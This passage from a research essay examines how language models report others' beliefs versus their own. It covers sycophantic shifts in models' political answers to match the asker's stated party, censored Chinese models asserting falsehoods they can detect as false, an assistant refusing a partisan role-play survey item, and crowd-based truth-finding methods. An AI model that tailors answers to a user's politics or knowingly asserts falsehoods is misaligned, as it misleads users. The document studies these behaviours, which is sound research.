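Kang and colleagues created the simulated partisans by having base models answer ten open-ended interview questions about a person's life, neighborhood, health and politics. Another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or included unrelated text. This produced about 41,000 life stories, from which the researchers chose ones that matched the demographics of the real respondents. A base model then read a story and answered the survey as that person. For comparison, the researchers tried prompts that only listed the person's party, age, income and other traits.

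The life stories made a large difference to the meta-perception gap. Real Republicans had a gap of 1.18 in the study's units, and the simulated Republicans had these:

| Base model | List of traits | Life story |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2.92 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.50 | 1.06 |

A negative number means the simulated Republicans instead underestimated how harshly Democrats judged the parties. With life stories, four of the five models came close to the real gap, but Qwen2 still more than doubled it.

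The results for the subversion gap were weaker. Real Democrats had a gap of 0.445 and real Republicans had a gap of 0.398. Qwen2 came fairly close with life stories, at 0.381 and 0.374, while Llama produced less than half the real gap for both parties. All five models produced smaller gaps than the real ones for both parties, so their simulated partisans misjudged opponents less than real partisans do.

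Kang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o with an existing method that has the model write expert-style notes on each person before predicting their answers. This method produced a subversion gap of 0.460 for Democrats, close to the real one, but its simulated partisans agreed with one another far too much. On the meta-perception gap, its simulated Democrats erred in the opposite direction from real Democrats.

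A model playing a Democrat might overestimate Republicans' extremism, as real Democrats do, but for a different reason. Models themselves often exaggerate the differences between the parties, so the model may be making its own error rather than reproducing one it has learned that Democrats make. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) shows that the model's error and Democrats' error can differ in size. A chatbot playing a Republican expressed more extreme environmental views than real Republicans did, but its views were still far closer to theirs than Democrats' guesses were. To separate the two errors, researchers could ask a model how Republicans feel and, separately, how Democrats think Republicans feel.

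Assistant training causes a different problem. When Kang and colleagues tried post-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer a question about closing voting stations in areas that support the other party. Another chat model gave its own moral judgement instead of the partisan's, answering "never" and explaining that it should "stand by what's fair and just".

### How well researchers know their own field

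People often misjudge opinion even within their own profession. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. The analysis covered 327 respondents who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements, then guessed what share of researchers with that publication record would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 40 to 60 percent.

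| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

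The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Researchers were much better at recognizing an even split, such as the one over whether models can understand language, than a large majority.

Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had an average error of 20.9 points, while those who were only slightly confident did best, at 18.5. The published results imply that someone who chose the middle range for every statement would have had an average error of about 16 points. Even experts can therefore do worse than someone who knows nothing about the field, and a model that beats their guesses may still have learned little about it.

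The scaling statement would make a good test for a model because it has three very different answers: the model's own view of whether the claim is true, the share of researchers who believed it in 2022 (17 percent), and the share of their colleagues they thought believed it (47 percent). Some methods also use such differences to look for the truth. However, the survey has been public for years, so a model might recall the figures. The 17 percent is also uncertain, because the respondents were mostly academics, more than half were in the United States, and they made up only about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified.

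Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling had misled researchers about each other's views. Models learn from much of the same discussion, so they might report what researchers wrongly think their peers believe as what researchers actually believe. This would be the reverse of GPT-4o mini's error in the climate study.

An experiment by YS shows how public statements can mislead a model in this way. In each simulated discussion, 16 of 20 copies of a model were instructed to oppose a policy privately but fit in with the group, and were told that most others seemed to support it. In public, 64 percent of these opponents were neutral or supportive with GPT-4o mini, and 87 percent with GPT-4o. Afterwards, the copies' estimates of how much of the group privately opposed the policy averaged 66 percent for GPT-4o mini and 49 percent for GPT-4o. The true figure was 80 percent.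 The prompts had encouraged this underestimate, and the discussion gave the copies little reason to correct it.

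## How assistants answer contested questions

A model can also repeat a view it attributes to someone else as its own answer. That person is most likely to be the user, because prompts often contain clues about who the user is, and because assistant training rewards replies that people like, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 5.75 percent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue, which call for a belief report.

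### Answers that change with the asker's party

Language models usually score left of center on political questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much this result depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they questioned GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, for which they also had the real answers of Democrats and Republicans.

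When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Between 57 and 63 percent of the time, their answers to the Pew survey questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 75 to 82 percent.

The researchers then ran a factorial experiment that varied what the asker said about themselves but kept the question and answer options the same. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". In a separate test on 30 questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

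| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (500 partisan questions, range across models) | Models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (30 questions, average) |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was a Republican, five of the six models ended up right of center on the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, with GPT-5 going from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o also moved right, but only to −0.50.

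The models moved much further for the Republican than for the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel put the ratio at eight to one, measured by how much closer the answers came to those of the asker's party. That ratio is unstable because the move toward Democrats was tiny and disappeared when the researchers averaged four runs. Part of the imbalance also arises because the answers were already close to Democrats' and had little room to get closer.

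A model could also take the sentence about being a Republican as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, and its answer would then be emulation, not an assertion. But the researchers also tried an asker who said only that they studied policy attitudes at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Answers still moved right, though by less, so role-play can't explain the whole shift. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that it probably explains some of it.

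The usual left lean may come partly from what models infer about who is asking. When models were asked to describe the person behind an unmarked question, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, and the models usually predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer.

This part of the argument is weaker. The models rated the unknown asker 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. They may have predicted that a centrist would want the Democratic answer because they were going to give that answer anyway. Leakage would then run in the opposite direction, from the model's own answer into its report of what someone else wants.

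Describing the asker as someone other than an academic also made little difference. On the 30 most partisan questions, telling the models that the asker was a retiree or "an ordinary American" moved their answers away from Democrats' by about 0.03 on average, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. A conservative Republican asker moved them by 0.47. If the left lean came mainly from an assumption that the asker is a liberal academic, a retiree should have reduced it more. The experiment is good evidence that stating the asker's party changes a model's answers, but it doesn't explain why models lean left when nobody states one.

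### Whether a model has a view of its own

GPT-5 gave mostly left-leaning answers to one asker and mostly right-leaning answers to another, so it is hard to say which set reflects its beliefs. Its answers to a prompt with no details about the asker are no better a guide to its beliefs, because real users mention their jobs, families and politics, and an assistant with memory may keep those details for months.

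Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define ideology as a pattern in what a model says. They had 43 models respond to 1,221 bills from Congress, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 survey questions, in the role of a legislator, a justice or a voter. This let them place the models on the same scales as real politicians, judges and voters. They describe the results as positions a model expresses in a particular role, and don't claim to have found a single underlying ideology.

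The models gave nearly identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt. This consistency does not show conviction, because a model could give each person the same answer every time and still give Republicans and Democrats different answers.

Views also varied by topic. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on immigration, for example, and to the right of strong Republicans on taxes, so its average position could look moderate even though few of its answers were. A claim that a model leans left should therefore specify the topic, the role and what the prompt revealed about the asker.

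Tests that compare a model's own view with its belief reports have the same difficulty. The λ measure described earlier shows how far a model's report of expert opinion leans toward the model's own answer. If the researcher gets the report in one conversation and the answer in another where the model has learned the asker's party, the result will mix that lean with the party's effect on the answer.

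### What readers notice

Researchers can also study political slant by asking people to judge the models' answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers for slant, which produced about 180,000 judgments. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

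Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by the models of Elon Musk's xAI. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it because it gives people no second chance. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

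The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in these answers on average, rated them as better and said they were more likely to use the model. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no broad agreement and that states differed over using it. With the instruction, the model gave a belief report about how far people disagree instead of an assertion about what the country should do.

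Ratings like these measure how an answer comes across, which matters to a company that wants both parties to trust its product. Democrats saw a left lean, which is also informative because they had less reason to object to it. But the ratings can't show whether an answer is accurate. Hall points out that people may see a correct statement as biased or a wrong one as neutral. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, which might make them seem fairer without adding information.

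The ratings also don't show whether a model tailors its answers to the person asking, because every participant read answers that the researchers had already collected. If participants had instead told a model their party and rated its reply, a model that agreed with each of them might have seemed fair to everyone.

A company might want a model to predict these ratings, since large surveys are expensive. The researchers found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased, and Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet do this accurately. Such a prediction is a belief report, because it describes how readers react to a text.

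### Chinese models on censored subjects

Beliefs other than the asker's can also affect an answer. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the religious movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. On these subjects the models often present the government's account as fact. Evidence can settle these claims even if a government denies them, so they are not contested claims.

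Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They asked 90 questions on 12 censored subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, and another company's model verified them. The researchers chose the questions from a pool of 960 because Qwen3-32B did especially badly on them, so the scores overstate how often the models are wrong about China in general.

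The Qwen models often made false statements but occasionally gave correct answers to the same questions, which suggests that they had learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues then tried to get the facts out without teaching them, by training the smaller model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Across ten answers to each question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26 to 73 percent.

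Simpler methods worked too, such as putting 16 correctly answered general-knowledge questions in the prompt before the sensitive one. The model probably wasn't copying the honesty of these examples, because ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness also helped. A long prompt may weaken the model's tendency to censor. The example questions also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty without help. No method eliminated the false answers.

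The Qwen models could also detect their own false answers. When the researchers showed a model its own answer but presented it as another model's work, the model could tell whether the answer was false almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini could. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

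So the same model would assert a claim to a user and then reject it as a reviewer. There was no obvious way to choose between a model's conflicting answers with the Republican and the Democrat, but here the answers can be checked against the facts, and the one the model gives as a reviewer is usually right.

A further test would be to ask a censored model what happened in Tiananmen Square and, in a separate conversation, what historians abroad say happened. If training had changed only what the model asserts, the model might still report the historians' account correctly. If training had suppressed the whole subject, both answers would be wrong. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but two examples from Casademunt and colleagues come close.

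When asked how policies in Xinjiang had "reportedly" affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always been committed to protecting those traditions, although it could have described the reports instead. In the other example, the prompt was laid out as a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" gave the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" was about to respond. The model continued as the unbiased AI and described restrictions on the Uyghur language. With this kind of prompt, it often included false claims as well, but presented them as what a censored model would say.

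The model could therefore keep the two accounts apart when the prompt assigned each to a different speaker. But the prompt also described the second speaker as more objective, so the model may have been responding to a request for the truth. A question about historians abroad would have to avoid describing them as more objective.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organized around five values, on October 29, 2026. Two of those values, honesty and transparency and supporting human agency, bear on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the first includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and the second means strengthening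 people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

The 2025 version had more specific headings, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under these headings, the model should be objective by default but able to present a partisan case on request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

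OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. A user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, so that the change is visible. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

By this standard, much of what Törnberg and Schimmel found is a failure, because a user who mentions being a Republican has not asked GPT-5 for Republican answers. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behavior. The Spec's October version adds guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. If applied badly, that guidance could make models more likely to adapt their answers to a user's politics.

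Anthropic takes a similar position on politics in Claude's constitution. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which the company says it wants Claude to lean toward "balanced information on political questions" and generally to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. The word "unsolicited" covers only opinions that Claude volunteers, so it leaves open how much Claude should say when a user asks for one. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document.

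Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99 percent on its own test of political even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small outside check with 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts. A judge model from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, the check can't confirm a figure as precise as 99 percent.

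A sycophantic model can also be symmetric. If it agreed with every conservative and every liberal to the same degree, it would treat the two sides equally, and neither side would learn what answers the other gets.

### When to assert and when to attribute

If a user asks whether people use only 10 percent of their brains, an assistant could reply that many people think so and that neuroscientists disagree. Both belief reports would be accurate, but the user might conclude that the question is open. The reply would create *false balance*, making the two positions seem more evenly matched than they are. The assistant should say that the claim is false. The number of people who believe the claim is a separate fact, useful mainly to someone who asks for it.

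Attribution works much better for the death penalty. No experiment can determine how to weigh justice for a victim against the risk of executing an innocent person. An assistant that simply tells the user to favor abolition, as Alibaba's model did, presents one way of weighing them as the correct answer. Describing who holds each view and why gives the user an accurate picture of the disagreement and lets them decide.

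Parts of the death penalty debate are factual, such as whether executions deter murder. An assistant can say how strong the evidence for deterrence is without taking a side on abolition. If it said only that supporters believe in deterrence and opponents don't, it would be avoiding a question that research can address. Whether an assistant asserts a claim or attributes it should therefore depend on the claim, not on whether the topic is political.

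Separating the claims takes judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticizes OpenAI for implying that a model can supply "important context" without entering the controversy. An answer on the death penalty that mentions wrongful convictions but not victims' families may favor one side even if it contains no false statements.

False balance can also occur when nobody knows who is right. An assistant that said experts are divided over AI's impact on the United States would be correct, but it would leave out that optimists outnumbered pessimists by nearly four to one in Pew's survey of AI experts. Giving the percentages, the survey's date and who was surveyed fixes this. It also makes the answer easier to check than "some people argue", which is true of almost any view.

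An assistant can attribute views precisely only if it reports accurately what people believe, and models have often exaggerated how far apart the parties are. A bad estimate can mislead a user as much as a bad opinion. When the assistant has no survey to rely on, it can explain the main positions and say that it doesn't know how common they are.

Critics can fairly call attribution evasive in some cases. A user who has read both sides and wants to know which argument is stronger gains little from another summary of them. Hall warns that neutrality can reinforce the status quo, and says that some matters of fact or principle should count for more than whether readers see a slant.

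One argument for reticence is that an assistant's opinions could influence millions of voters. The evidence is mixed. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side, it moved people's attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than an ordinary conversation did. The researchers detected no effect from ordinary conversations, and could rule out one as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. An opinion mentioned in passing may therefore influence voters less than sustained advocacy, though the experiment doesn't show what months of conversations with the same assistant would do.

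Another possible advantage of attribution is that the right answer doesn't depend on who asks. If 56 percent of experts held a view in 2024, a Republican and a Democrat should both hear 56 percent. Researchers could test whether they do by adapting Törnberg and Schimmel's design. They would keep the sentences about the asker's party, ask what share of each party gives each answer, and check whether the percentages change with the asker's party.

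## Using predictions of others' answers to find the truth

Some researchers have tried to settle disagreements by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. If one answer is more common than people predicted, the people who gave it may know something that the rest don't. A language model could supply the predictions, or a group of models could replace the people.

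### Paying people to be honest

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring rule called the *Bayesian truth serum*. It is meant for questions with no answer key, such as whether a scientist has ever bent the rules of good research. Each respondent answers the question and predicts the share of people who will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then receives this score:

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

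Here x_k is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. In the second term, y_j is the respondent's own prediction for each answer j, and α is a positive weight. This term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it gives people a reason to predict carefully.

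The first term rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a study in which researchers asked students if they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said they would. The willing students predicted that 61 percent of others would do it, while the unwilling students predicted 30 percent.

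Suppose each student trusts their own prediction and knows what both kinds of student predict. The table shows the first term of the score each student would expect for each answer.

| Student | Expects this share to say yes | Expects this average prediction of yes | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 61% | 46% | +0.28 | −0.23 |
| Unwilling | 30% | 37% | −0.21 | +0.18 |

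A willing student expects the unwilling ones to underestimate how many people will say yes, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. An unwilling student expects the same of "no", so both do best by telling the truth.

The proof assumes a large group whose members share the same background knowledge, reason correctly from their own view to other people's, and expect everyone else to be honest. Even then, the score rewards people for reporting what they think, not for being right. Both kinds of student earn points for honesty, whether or not wearing the sign is a good idea.

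### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the truth. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 percent say "yes", but the average prediction is that 75 percent will. "No" then gets 35 percent against a predicted 25 percent, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

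Most people who say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania know only that it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, but the informed people vote no.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. Imagine that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures, but not which world they live in. Each person's prediction is an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely they think each world is:

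predicted share of yes = 0.90 × P(it is the capital) + 0.60 × P(it is not)

Anyone with some doubt will predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. In the real world 60 percent do, which is below almost every prediction. The general proof works the same way. An answer always gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the one where it is wrong, so predictions that mix the two worlds will underestimate the votes for the correct answer.

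People's votes and stated confidence are not enough to find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues proved this with two idealized cases, one about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
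| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers are opposite. Only the predictions distinguish the two cases.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 percent fewer errors on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions added little information. Dermatologists answered the skin lesion questions, so the results suggest that the method can also help when everyone in the group has some expertise.

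Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to rankings. They asked 720 people to rank four items, on subjects such as geography and films, and to predict how others would answer. Combining the votes and predictions worked better than ordinary voting methods, even when neither alone was better than random guessing. The questions in both this study and the 2017 study had known answers.

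### How a fringe view can win

The rule can fail on a contested claim even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 10 percent of a population hold a false fringe view and predict that 15 percent do. The other 90 percent rarely meet anyone who holds the view and predict 3 percent. The average prediction is 0.10 × 15 + 0.90 × 3 = 4.2 percent. Actual support is higher, at 10 percent, so the fringe view is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it as true.

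This example violates the assumption that everyone knows how common the view would be if it were true and how common it would be if it were false. If they did, every prediction would lie between those two figures, and actual support would equal one of them. Actual support could then never be above one person's prediction and below another's, but here it is 10 percent, between predictions of 3 and 15 percent. Most of these people don't know how many others hold the fringe view.

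Checking for this contradiction would miss some cases. If the fringe group predicted 8 percent support instead of 15, every prediction would be below the actual figure, just as the theory requires for a true answer. A small group of experts with evidence that the public hasn't seen could produce the same numbers.

The proof also requires that people be more likely to hold a view if it is true. A reader commenting on *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quoted the example of whether homeopathy cures cancer. If just as many people would believe that it does whether or not it was true, the number of believers is not evidence either way. If that number is higher than people predicted, this shows only that they underestimated how common the belief is.

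In the survey of language researchers described earlier, 17 percent agreed that scaling up could solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47 percent would agree. The rule would therefore select the answer that scaling can't do this. The skeptics may have had better evidence, but if public discussion had misled researchers about each other's views, as Michael and colleagues suggested, skepticism would be surprisingly popular even if the skeptics were wrong.

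People with a stake in the result could also manipulate it by predicting that hardly anyone holds the view they favor, which would make that view look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues warn about this for controversial political and environmental forecasts, and suggest using the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest predictions.

*Surprising Popularity* argues that such rewards can encourage people to coordinate instead of looking for the truth. Someone who knows from detailed legal history that the official records name the wrong capital would still earn more by giving the city in the records, because other people will consult the records too. People who answer the same question every day could repeat yesterday's answer. The rewards work best when finding the truth is the easiest way for people to reach the same answer, and the post suggests isolating respondents to make other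 ways of coordinating harder.

Using a model to supply the predictions would add another source of error. Some models' estimates of what people think others believe are skewed toward the actual level of support, which would shrink the difference between predicted and actual support that the rule depends on.

### Crowds of language models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with five open-weight models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each yes-or-no question, they collected 25 answers from each model, another 25 answers with a confidence rating, and 25 predictions of what percentage of language models would say yes.

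They combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently beat a single answer. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, in percent.

| Questions | Average single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
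| 35 very hard expert questions | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| 100 factual questions | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| 100 commonsense questions | 75.6 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| 100 questions about future events | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.0 |

With so few questions, these small differences could easily be chance. Pooling the answers from all five models, 125 per question, didn't consistently help either. On questions about future events, every method did about as well as a coin toss. That result is hard to interpret, because no way of combining answers can help if none of the models has useful information about what will happen.

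Some of the commonsense scores also look unreliable. GPT-oss-120B's individual answers were right 65 percent of the time on average, but its majority answers were right only 41 percent of the time. For both figures to be correct, the model would have to be almost evenly split on many questions. With splits that close, a different randomness setting would often change the most common answer, but it did so on only 1.5 percent of the commonsense questions across the models.

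### The rule that worked backward

As a diagnostic, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the surprisingly popular rule, choosing the answer that was less common than the models had predicted. The reversed rule was right on 28 of the 35 expert questions (80 percent), but did about as well as guessing on the other three sets.

The 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. Each of the five models had a majority answer that was right on only 9 to 29 percent of these questions, so reversing it would have been right about 71 to 91 percent of the time, without using any predictions. An appendix to the study claims large gains for the ordinary, unreversed rule on these questions, but its own results contradict this, since the rule was right on 8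 to 29 percent for single models.

The study also concludes that models predict one another's answers much better than they identify the truth. Their predictions of the vote closely tracked the actual vote, while their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues show this in words and charts but don't give a single figure for the difference.

However, predicting the vote may not have required much skill. If models usually agree, a model can predict the others well by assuming they will answer as it does. A better test would use questions the models disagree on and check whether each model can predict that the others will answer differently from it.

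### Why shared errors defeat the method

A majority vote helps when the voters make different mistakes. If five models are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If all five always give the same answer, the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time.

The models' errors were far from independent. When more than one model got a question wrong in a mathematics benchmark, the models gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, even though there was no right answer. This suggests the models share habits as well as knowledge, though a shared preference for a certain letter doesn't explain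 why they would make the same mistake about history.

The surprisingly popular rule is supposed to work even when most of the crowd is wrong, but it needs a minority who know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong. Twenty-five answers from one model rarely include such a minority, because they all come from the same training and differ because of random sampling, not because some draw on information the others lack.

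If the answers are unanimous, the rule can't correct them. Suppose all 125 answers are "yes" and the models predict on average that 95 percent will say yes. "Yes" is 5 points more common than predicted, so the rule selects it whether or not it is true.

Other studies have had more success combining models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed two methods, one called Inverse Surprising Popularity, that account for how models differ and how their answers are correlated. Both beat standard methods on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on other data, including data from a real healthcare program. So information about how models' answers are related can be useful, at least on tasks where researchers can check the results.

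*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a small neural network and a simple statistical model, both trained to combine language models' forecasts, achieved lower Brier scores (the average squared error of a probability forecast) than any single language model or traditional averaging method. This task differs from the one Denisov-Blanch and colleagues set, because learning to combine forecasts requires past questions with known outcomes.

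Some of the differences between the forecasters came from their training data. The advantage of leading models over smaller ones fell from 35.8 to 8.9 percent when *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* counted only questions settled after every model's training had ended. A crowd of models can seem good at prediction simply because some of them were trained on text that included the outcomes.

### Surprisingly likely answers

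An earlier study got better results from a related idea without using a crowd. Goel, in *On The Truthfulness of ‘Surprisingly Likely’ Responses of Large Language Models*, treats the pieces of text a model learned from as the respondents. For each possible answer, the method calculates this ratio:

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the answer after the question. The denominator is the probability it gives to the same words after only a question mark. Dividing by the denominator prevents an answer from being chosen just because it is common in general. For example, Amsterdam is more famous than The Hague, so a model might name it too readily when asked where the Dutch government has its headquarters.

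Goel tested this on base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question came with a list of possible answers. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

| Model | Most likely answer | Most likely, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
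| GPT-2 XL | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34 | 54 | 58 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37 | 51 | 58 |

The improvement for LLaMA-2 7B is 24 points, but adjusting for length alone gives 20 of those points. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because every extra word makes the exact wording less likely. So only 4 to 7 points of the gain for the LLaMA models are specific to surprisingly likely answers. The method did more for GPT-2, where adjusting for length hardly helped.

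TruthfulQA may also favor unusual answers. Goel found that accuracy could rise to 66 percent when the method gave even less weight to how well an answer fit the question and even more to how rare its words were. Goel did not recommend this, because a method that barely uses the question would do badly elsewhere. On two ordinary tests of commonsense reasoning, the original ratio usually helped or made little difference.

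The results varied by subject. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 36 to 80 percent on conspiracy theories but fell from 60 to 10 percent on politics and from 75 to 8 percent on misinformation. Goel points out that in many of the categories that got worse, the benchmark accepted only "I have no comment" as an answer. That phrase could follow almost any question, so it is rarely *surprisingly* likely after a particular one. A method like this would therefore discourage a model from declining to take a side, even though declining is often the best response to a contested claim.

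Goel deliberately tested only questions with objectively right answers. The method uses the probability of a phrase after a question mark, not belief reports. That probability depends on how common the words are rather than on the model's estimate of how many people believe the claim.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods that score people's answers against one another when there is no answer key. The Bayesian truth serum is one of them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted another version for language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then reads another participant's answer and estimates it again. The second participant's score is:

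score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

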